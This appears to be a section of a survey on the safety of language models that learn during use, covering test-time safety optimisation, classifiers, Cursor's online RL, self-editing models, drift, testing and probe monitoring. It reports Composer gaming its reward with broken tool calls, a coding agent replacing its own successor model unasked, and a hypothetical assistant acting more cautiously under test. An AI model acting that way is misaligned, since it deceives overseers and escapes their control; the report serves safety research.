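Such a check adds almost no compute to a seven-minute ARC run, but it could take several times as much compute as an update consisting of a few quick steps on five short examples. Running it after every batch in TTT-E2E would be impractical, because it would mean processing 15,000 tokens of test material for each 1,000 tokens of text. A single check at the end of the prompt would be practical but would miss updates the model makes while it answers.

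Even with a 2% false-alarm rate, a million requests would produce about 20,000 false alarms, compared with 100 real ones if one request in 10,000 is an attack. The operator can, however, respond to each alarm by discarding the update and answering with the released weights, without having to investigate every case. After a false alarm, the user loses only the benefit of the update.

### Test-time updates that aim at safety

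An operator can also use optimisation at test time to make an answer safer. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) leave the weights unchanged and adjust the embeddings of the prompt's tokens until a separate moderation service rates the answer harmless.

The service returns only scores, so the software can't compute a gradient directly. It estimates one by trial and error. Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the harmfulness score of the resulting answer. The software adds random noise Uᵢ to X in N different ways, generates an answer each time, and computes

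g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ
X ← X − ηg / ‖g‖

where μ sets the amount of noise. Noise that makes the answer more harmful pushes X in the opposite direction. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step the same size, and a further rule keeps X pointing in nearly the same direction as the original prompt. The process stops when the score falls below 0.1, or after ten steps.

On 2,000 harmful prompts written to get past refusals, the number of answers that the moderation service flagged fell from 218 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3-14B, but only from 278 to 59 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Optimisation took an average of 8 to 29 seconds per prompt, depending on the model and the test set, although most prompts to the Llama model needed none because the first answer already scored low enough.

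These results are less impressive than the zeros suggest. The same service guided the optimisation and graded the outcome, so a harmful answer that fooled the service would count as a success. The experiments also generated only 128 tokens per answer, so they don't show whether longer answers stay harmless.

The method treats the model as a black box, so an operator could run it on the updated weights after a per-request update. Saglam and Kalogerias caution that it strengthens a model's existing safety training and can't replace it, and they explain the weaker result for Gemma 3 this way. An update that destroyed most of a model's refusals might leave too little safety training for the method to strengthen. Test-Time Immunization, described in the previous section, does change weights, but an operator can't combine it with a full reset because the reset would delete the adapter it relies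 on.

### Classifiers outside the model

Input and output classifiers are separate models or programs that read the text going into and coming out of the main model, so updates to the main model's weights can't change them. This is an advantage over activation probes for models that change during use. Microsoft applies content filters by default to all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes its filters as a barrier that blocks harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour.

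An input classifier can also screen the examples a user supplies for training, one request at a time. An output classifier is more valuable here because it evaluates the answer, however the model produced it. It can catch harmful answers that result from harmless training data, which screening cannot prevent.

However, classifiers miss some harmful answers, and the model's refusals normally prevent some of these. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers and the model complies with 2% of harmful requests, about one harmful request in 1,000 succeeds. If an update raises compliance to 90%, about 45 in 1,000 succeed, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. Attackers who can train the model might also teach it to answer in a code that the classifier can't decode.

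## Updates that outlast the request

Some operators keep a weight update and answer later requests with it instead of resetting the model. The model can then improve with use, which researchers call continual learning. But its mistakes also last, and one person's data can change the answers that other people get.

### What changes when an operator keeps updates

Sun and colleagues took gradient steps on each photograph before classifying it. They also tried keeping each update for the next photograph instead of resetting the weights. When all the photographs in a stream had the same kind of noise, keeping the updates improved accuracy more than resetting did, because the network adapted further to that noise with each photograph.

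Small errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose each update moves the weights a distance of 0.01. If 10,000 updates point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and the weights end up about 1 from where they started. If the updates all point the same way, perhaps because users consistently reward flattery, the weights end up 100 from where they started.

New training can also damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured it in models that learned new categories in stages through LoRA adapters. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, accuracy on the earlier stages had fallen by an average of 86 percentage points by the end of training. The loss was only about 4 points when the researchers ignored the trained output layer and matched each question to the category with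 the most similar activations. The network still held most of the information needed to classify the questions, but the output layer no longer used it correctly. Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting if the adapter keeps changing.

The source of the training data matters too. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that models forget less when they learn from scores on their own answers than when they learn from data produced elsewhere. Cho, Song and colleagues found a similar difference for refusals.

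Who bears these risks depends on where the operator stores the updates. A separate adapter for each user confines most of the damage to that user. Storing the adapters is affordable. A rank-16 adapter for four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers takes up about 34 megabytes, so a million users would need 34 terabytes. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for each user would take about 16,000 terabytes. Serving many users at once is a bigger obstacle than storage, as with per-request adapters. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates shared by many people, or custom models for companies that can pay for them.

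With shared online updates, the operator keeps changing a single set of weights as requests arrive. Any user's text can then affect the output everyone else gets. The model might repeat a private fact from that text, or learn something false that the user deliberately tried to teach it. Frequent retraining also pools data from many users, but it updates a copy of the model and then swaps it in, so each request still uses a fixed checkpoint and the operator can test the new one first.

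### What companies have deployed

The best-documented commercial example is Cursor, which makes a programming editor. It frequently retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept.

In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

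0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. For a suggestion s in a piece of code c that earned reward R, the basic update is

W ← W + ηR ∇ln P(s | c)

Each update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The update calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to collect more data. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests. Running cycles back to back would produce 12 to 16 versions a day.

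The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes using the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, Cursor released a new checkpoint every five hours. The agent's edits survived 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit the reward by making broken tool calls to avoid negative scores and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

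SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in December 2026. Both posts predate the new name, so the training schedule may have changed.

The large labs have been more cautious in public. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* said that no leading model could yet learn by updating its weights during use, although Google's Jeff Dean had mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models. As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced a general-purpose model that keeps weight changes from individual conversations. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude store text instead.

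### Comparing methods for continual learning

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The researchers trained the model in stages and tested it on earlier and later material along the way.

| Method | What carries over to the next stage |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A system prompt that the software repeatedly rewrites and tests |
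| ACE | A playbook of notes that the software edits |
| SFT | All the weights, trained on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights, trained to stay close to the previous stage's model |
| GRPO | All the weights, trained on rewards for correct answers |
| SDPO | All the weights, trained on preferences between the previous model's own answers |
| Cartridges | A small trained component that stores a text; the main model stays frozen |
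| In-Place TTT | Nothing, because the weights reset after each input |

The first test had three unrelated stages of 500 examples each: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all the gain after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three. Cartridges and In-Place TTT showed no steady improvement.

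The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged only 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, but it was the only weight-training method that learned them without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

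In the third test, the model read company reports from 2015 to 2020 in order and predicted whether each company's shares would rise over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded lucky guesses. The noise also makes this task a poor way to rank the methods.

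The last test covered only two methods and used chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. SFT on a stronger agent's work raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

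No method did well on everything, and the prompt-based methods also forgot, so forgetting isn't limited to weight updates. In-Place TTT predictably did poorly because it resets after every input and can't accumulate knowledge. The study mostly used one small model, and none of its tasks measured refusals. SDFT's result on unchanged facts suggests caution about relying on similar training to preserve refusals. Staying close to the previous model didn't protect knowledge missing from the new training data, and ordinary training data contains few harmful requests.

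### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model write changes to its own weights as computer code, without gradients. They used Qwen3.5-27B, whose layers mix Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. The model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice mathematics problems.
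2. It writes Python code to inspect and change its weight matrices. The software blocks gradients and optimisers.
3. It can request up to 20 runs of its own weights. Some inspect its activations, while others compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems with the same random seeds.
4. The software tests the chosen edit once on 256 reserved problems, and the model then submits or withdraws it.

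The model reasons with the same weights throughout the session, and edits affect only the test runs. In five of the first eight sessions, the model submitted nothing. The other three produced the edits below, which Fan and colleagues tested on 490 new problems with eight answers to each.

| Session | Edit | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | None | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 57.8% |
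| 2 | Changed layer 63 along a direction the model had measured | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8% |

The gain in session 8 was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1. The gain in session 1 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Fan and colleagues also say that accuracy only rises over the eight sessions, treating the latest submitted edit as the model in use. But every session started from the released weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Three edits of different quality would arrive in rising order one time in six by chance. In the opposite order, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a useful edit, but not that it can keep improving itself.

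The best edit was very simple. The time-step bias c helps to set a Gated DeltaNet layer's decay gate, the fraction of its memory that it keeps at each token:

a = exp(−A ln(1 + eˣ⁺ᶜ))

Here x depends on the current token and A is a positive number set in training. If A is 1 and x + c is 0, the layer keeps 50% of its memory. Raising c by 0.5 reduces this to 38%, so the layer forgets faster. Faster forgetting may have helped the model break out of loops. The unedited model missed many answers because it ran out of its 16,384 tokens, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. A higher token limit might have recovered some of those answers without any edit.

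In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, which cut its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and capped its extreme values. This restored accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model also capped values in 19 other matrices; changing only the damaged one would have restored accuracy to 55.0%. The repair also worked for questions about images, raising accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

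The smaller models did badly when each had one session to edit its own weights. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had broken it, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This fits the researchers' claim that the ability appears with scale, although one session per smaller model is weak evidence.

The reported tests cover mathematics and images, not refusals or other safety behaviour. Fan and colleagues say that people should evaluate every model produced this way for safety and approve it before use. Their software gave the model a function that weakens what a matrix W writes along a direction u:

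W ← W − αuuᵀW

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* removes refusals in essentially this way, with α set to 1 and u set to the refusal direction. Blocking gradients therefore doesn't protect refusals, and a model that evaluates its edits only by mathematics scores could weaken its refusals without its tests detecting the change.

Fan and colleagues asked their model to edit itself, but in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, a coding agent changed a model without being asked to. While doing routine maintenance on an application, the agent fine-tuned and replaced the open-weight model that powered both the application and future instances of the agent. The experiments also showed that training started by an agent can remove refusals. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the agent had access to weights, training tools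 and a way to deploy the result.

### Could deployment change a model's goals?

The LessWrong sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* argues that learning during deployment could change what a model tries to achieve. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (June 2026), describes three ways this could happen. The risks would be greatest if updates could move a model arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint and people couldn't read what it had learned.

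The first is that developers lose control over how the model generalises from its training. A developer can choose training tasks that don't reward deception, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people in sales who become more manipulative over time. It also cites emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

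This part of the argument has the most experimental support, though the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Composer's broken tool calls are a real example of an agent learning something from users' reactions that its developer didn't want. But this was a bad habit rather than a new goal, and Cursor was able to notice it.

A model might also revise its own objectives by reasoning about them. The post uses researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. This way, a person might move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total welfare. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might notice that these aims conflict and decide that one outranks the others. A model without lasting memory loses that conclusion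 when the conversation ends, but a continual learner could keep it.

The post supports this claim mostly with conceptual arguments, and it acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents will question their main goals at all. Geng and colleagues found that debate in the context considerably changed GPT-5's stated positions. This shows that discussion can change a model's stated views, but not that a model would arrive at a simpler set of values or act on it for months.

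Finally, values could spread between instances of a model through shared memories or shared weights. The post cites the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an instance a reason to shape its successors. As evidence, it points to chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts recreating them elsewhere. This evidence is observational, and the personas depended on people to spread them. Irregular's experiment shows that an agent can alter its successors directly, but the agent replaced a model during maintenance, which isn't evidence that it was trying to pass on values.

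The post also argues that continual learning would take away safety training's "last-mover advantage". At present, developers can apply safety training last, after a model has learned its other abilities and before people use it. A model that keeps training on the job could lose some of that safety training. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier support this concern, because even harmless data weakened refusals in several models.

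Frequent retraining gives developers more control than live updates do. A developer could end each retraining cycle with a short round of safety training, and the post suggests something similar for agents redeployed daily. Live updates have no natural point for this, so the post instead suggests holding back each update until a monitor has approved the output it would reinforce.

Some developers remove hazardous material from a model's original training data so the model never learns it. A continual learner could still pick up that material during use, and an attacker could supply it in small pieces that a filter would have trouble recognising.

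Continual learning could also help with safety, because a developer who saw a new kind of failure could train the model to handle it without waiting for the next major version. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to agents with unlimited, unreadable updates and may use such agents mostly internally, but competition from open models could change this.

### Text memory or weight updates

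All of this matters less if models can learn on the job without changing their weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a LessWrong post by HunterJay, argues that they mostly can. After each task, the model writes short notes that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up later. Developers could train this skill by scoring how well a fresh instance performs with the notes.

HunterJay uses invented numbers to illustrate how long the space for notes in a model's context could last. If the current task needs half of a 1-million-token context, 500,000 tokens remain for notes. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, that space would last 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it would last 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could use the notes and condense them, whereas personal weights would need retraining for each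 new model.

Critics reply that notes can't replace every kind of learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a model reading its context probably recombines concepts it already has, while weight updates could form new ones. A commenter on that essay adds that much of what an employee learns is skill and unwritten knowledge of how an organisation works. The sequence's third post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes on the hardest case, an AI system that invents one new field after another without human help. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this, but argues that if they can, they will have to update their weights. Few jobs require this, so Byrnes's objection leaves most of HunterJay's argument intact.

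Experiments don't yet settle the dispute. The July comparison concluded that prompt-based methods were insufficient in most settings. But most of its evidence came from an 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, and HunterJay expects stronger models to write and use notes much better. The larger model in the Gmail test benefited from its playbook at every chain length. A system that recorded lessons as text also beat test-time training on five mathematical tasks. Notes look adequate for facts and routines, while the case for updating weights is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words.

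Notes are also easier to correct than weights. But the third post points out that an agent could copy its files and use them to start another agent without stealing any weights. HunterJay adds that training a model to keep its notes short could make them so dense that people struggle to read them.

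## Testing and monitoring a model that changes in use

A deployed system that learns, whether by keeping notes or by updating its weights, can start to behave differently from the version that testers examined. Testers therefore need to know how the system changes as well as how it behaved at release.

### What a release test assumes

A release test examines one checkpoint, but developers use the result to support claims about how the model will behave for many people over many months. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to the checkpoint W₀, and it answers 10 of them. The developer then takes 1% as the failure rate for every user until the next version is released.

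Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this inference relies on two kinds of invariance. User invariance means two people who send the same input get answers from the same probability distribution. Temporal invariance means the same input gets answers from the same distribution on any date. Both hold if W₀ computes every answer and the input includes everything the model can see.

A temporary update doesn't break either kind. The models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, reset their fast weights to learned starting values between sequences, so the same prompt produces the same updates in March and in September. The inference fails at a narrower step, when testers apply results from the weights they examined to the weights that produce the answer. If they used only short prompts, or switched the updates off, their 1% applies to W₀, not to the updated weights. They can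 fix this by testing the complete system on long and varied inputs, including any examples or retrieved texts it trains on.

A persistent update breaks temporal invariance, because the same input can get a different answer once the weights have changed. Separate adapters for each user also break user invariance. Better test prompts for W₀ can't solve this, because later answers will come from weights that don't exist yet.

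### How behaviour can drift

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe three levels at which a model can keep learning, which are its context, an external store and its weights. Changes to the context end with the session, while changes to the external store or the weights carry over to later sessions.

Test-time training is hard to place in this scheme. Pacchiardi and colleagues list it at the weight level on their project website, but a TTT layer that resets after each document carries no weight changes into the next session.

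Comparing billions of weights would tell a tester little, so they describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). They expect five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Guardrail degradation | Refusals weaken over time |
| Propensity cross-contamination | Rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often |
| Unbalanced specialisation | Fine-tuning for one field damages performance in others |
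| Cross-domain transfer | Adding code to the original training data improved reasoning in ordinary language |
| Capability degradation | A model becomes less accurate as its context gets very long |

Most of the documented cases come from ordinary training or long contexts. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in a model that learns during use.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It passes its release tests and then drifts over six months. It picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers doing legitimate work. It also learns that people who push back on a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise formal, systematic questioning and behave more cautiously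 under test than in ordinary use.

The weakening of refusals is the most convincing of these, because user satisfaction can't reveal the mistake when a criminal who gets working malware is as satisfied as a security professional who does. Learning to recognise tests is less likely to happen by accident, since CodeBot would need to encounter test-like conversations while learning and benefit from treating them differently.

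### Counting the states to test

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at the 2025 CoLLAS conference on lifelong learning, Chan argues that current tests use too many tokens to repeat continually. In one scenario, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which makes 720,000 new states a day. Running a refusal test of 130,000 tokens, the size used in an earlier example, on every state would take about 94 billion tokens a day. In another scenario, half the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about them. With roughly 3 billion assistants, each updated once a day, the same test would take 390 trillion tokens a day.

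Testers also don't know before release which states will occur. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 sessions, there are 10 kinds of session, and each update depends only on the kind of session and the weights before the update.

| Arrangement | States that actually occur | Possible final states |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every session | At most 10 | 10 |
| Separate weights for each user, never reset | Up to 20,000 | Up to 10²⁰ for each user |
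| One shared set of weights, never reset | Up to 20,000 | Up to 10 to the power of 20,000 |

Resetting the model after each session keeps the number of possible histories small. Without resets, each session multiplies that number by 10, so 20 sessions give 10²⁰ histories. This count overstates the difficulty of testing, since many histories lead to nearly the same behaviour. If the order of sessions made no difference, each user would have about 10 million possible final states. Testing every one would still be infeasible.

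### Testing sequences of interactions

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour takes as it learns. Testers would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real users. Some sessions would follow scripts, some of them hostile. In others, simulated users would react to the system's answers, or the system would choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the testers would pause learning to measure the system's capabilities and propensities.

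The results would also provide training data for a monitor that forecasts a system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming interactions, and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. The proposal cites an existing model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context, but it gives no equivalent for weight updates.

Long-term forecasting may be impossible if small differences grow quickly. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical systems starts at 0.001 and doubles every ten sessions. After 100 sessions it is about 1. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 sessions.

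A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Sandbox testing can show that a dangerous attractor exists but can't rule one out, because a rare series of inputs could lead to one even if every test run ends in harmless behaviour. An attacker can also search for such inputs.

Developers could avoid some of this by choosing update rules that make differences shrink, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call contractive. The gated delta rule, used in the fast-weight layers of several released models, has this property within a single layer. If two copies of the memory differ by a matrix D and then receive the same keys, values and gates, the difference becomes

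D ← aD(I − bkkᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, a is the decay gate and b is the write strength. When k has length 1, the new difference is at most a times the old one. With a = 0.9, it falls below 1% of its original size after 44 tokens. A whole network offers no such guarantee, because a difference in one layer changes the keys and values that reach the next.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. These proposals are untested. The researchers recommend starting with the chatbots and memory features already in use, which would show whether trajectories are predictable before anyone relies on the method for systems whose weights change.

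### Tests, limits and records

A simpler step is to test the model after a standard set of updates. Testers could have it read a novel, a technical manual, ordinary chats and a dialogue in which an assistant helps with crimes, and run the refusal test after each. Testing twenty such updates would take 2.6 million tokens, which is practical for a single release. This would address much of the problem for a system that resets. If a system keeps its updates, testers could repeat the refusal test after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates to see whether refusals keep weakening or level off.

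After release, testers can sample live instances. If they choose 300 at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of instances are faulty. Among 3 billion personal assistants, up to about 30 million could still be faulty. Sampling is good at finding common problems but would probably miss an attack that changed only a few instances.

Chan warns that a model could learn from repeated tests, so it might adapt to the tests instead of becoming safer. Testers can prevent direct learning by copying the weights and testing the copy with updates switched off. The tests can still shape the model indirectly if the operator keeps only the updates that pass. Changing the questions regularly would help limit this.

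Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. This method suits a changing model because testers don't need an up-to-date list of correct answers. However, Chan notes that nobody has yet applied it to continual learning.

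Operators could also limit how far a model may change, using what the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls drift bounds. A model that moved too far from its tested state would automatically need a new test. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Distance between weights is easy to compute but can miss dangerous changes, since Bakman and colleagues built models that became unsafe after one small step. A short refusal test is more relevant, and the before-and-after detector described earlier could also check for training on harmful answers with little compute.

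The limit has to apply to the total change since the tested checkpoint, as with caps on the size of updates. If it applied to each update separately, 100 updates could each lower the refusal rate by half a percentage point without triggering a 1-point limit.

When something goes wrong, investigators may need to replay the updates to reconstruct the weights that produced the answer. Even a complete log of the data, settings, random choices and software version may not reproduce those weights exactly. Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of Nvidia chip, the V100 and the A100, and the activations matched bit for bit at only 1 of 17 layers. The differences changed a monitor's false-alarm rate by less than 0.3% of its value, so they hardly matter for a single answer. They could grow over thousands of updates, especially if one changes a word that the model then trains on.

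Saving snapshots limits this problem, because investigators only have to replay the updates since the last one. A 34-megabyte adapter saved every hour takes up about 300 gigabytes a year, which is trivial for one shared adapter but expensive for a million personal ones. The records also contain users' text, and deleting a person's data may make later states impossible to rebuild.

Good records can help operators repair a model as well as explain its behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a case in which preference training taught the open model OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. The researchers used a probe to find the training examples responsible, which required a record of the training data and not only the final weights. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%.

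### Activation probes after an update

Fine-tuning can make activation probes outdated, but the damage depends heavily on what the probe detects. Duan tested four kinds of probe against 12 kinds of update. Across all updates, including the mostly harmless quantized versions, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but no longer lay along the directions the old probes used.

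Other work found that probes rank requests well even after larger changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. The probes kept a similar AUC on chat and reasoning models derived from the originals, although the direction that marked harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so the old and new directions still overlapped a great deal. Shire and Kim likewise found AUC changes of no more than 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons. They averaged activations over many tokens and trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used only the last token and at most 700 examples. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

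A monitor can stop working well even if its AUC is stable, because AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, by one standard deviation, AUC stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%.

The threshold can also fail by missing harmful prompts, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The v0.2 release also changed some of the model's configuration, so the new weights may not be the only cause. False alarms fell too, so an operator watching for a rise in them would have missed the problem.

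Both groups found repairs that need no new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations h back to the old ones. The frozen probe then reads Ah instead of h. In a test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of mapping, it preserved AUC but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of their study.

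These repairs are practical for a model that an operator retrains every few hours, but not for one that changes with every request, since each new set of weights would have to process the stored prompts first.

Researchers have fitted probes to models with fast weights. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes Qwen3.5-27B, which has Gated DeltaNet layers, and reports a low probe error of 0.036 with a million labelled examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies ten probes built on the base version of that model to a modified version. Neither experiment was designed to test whether writes to the fast-weight memory make a probe less reliable, and there seems to be no published test of this.

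The closest discussion is in *TTT in VLA Models* (2026), which studies robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It proposes using linear probes to check whether a fast-weight memory retains information such as the direction of a grasp. It also proposes holding the current input fixed while swapping in a correct memory, an incorrect one or the starting weights. The researchers found probe analysis difficult on their own later data because the objects were in random positions. The swapping method would suit safety probes well because, with the input fixed, any change in a probe's score would have to come from the memory.

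### Learned features after an update

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that testers will eventually be able to monitor the mechanisms that make a model refuse requests, instead of sampling its answers. If 50 internal features implemented refusal, for example, software could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps detect damage before the model's answers changed. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

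Researchers usually find such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret individual features. *From Weights to Features* (2026) keeps an SAE frozen while LoRA adapters learn one task after another, and measures how far each feature moves from its original value. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also uses one fixed dictionary across checkpoints to see which features training strengthens or suppresses.

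A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal changes that cruder measurements miss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But the similarity of the SAE features at a late layer was 0.557 after 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task and 0.707 after 2,000 examples of safety training. A monitor set to retest the model when the similarity of raw activations fell below 0.95 would therefore never have triggered a test.

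The features may have kept their meaning despite the lower figures. Features switch on only above a threshold, so a small change in activations can turn many of them on or off. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning mainly changed a small group of features related to the task. Performance in mathematics fell quickly when those features were removed, but not when random ones were.

An SAE can become less accurate when its model is trained repeatedly. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time only on text from the previous round's model. They also trained control models on real text for the same number of steps. An SAE fitted to the original model described the self-trained models less accurately than the controls, and the gap grew with each round. In Gemma, the early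 layer hardly changed and the late layer changed most.

Updating the SAE mostly restored its accuracy, but in Pythia the information that had been concentrated in a few features was now spread over many. A tester watching only the original few would have missed some of that information. Gemma showed no such lasting effect. The experiment is more extreme than ordinary use, where a model would also read text written by people. Each series of models also had only one training run.

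A model may not have a separate set of safety features to watch. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models and found that the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. This is a problem for proposals to freeze the "safety part" of a model and let the rest learn. The finding doesn't rule out monitoring features, but an alarm might often mean only that the model had learned something useful.

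### Fixed weights and unpredictable behaviour

One objection is that testers already face a changing system, since context alone changed models' stated positions in Geng and colleagues' experiments. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreak resistance measured in one default set-up may not hold for the same model in others.

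Monitors can also fail when the weights are fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the model's consciousness as true and true ones as false, although it still worked on basic science questions. A conversation written by a model other than Gemma had the same effect.

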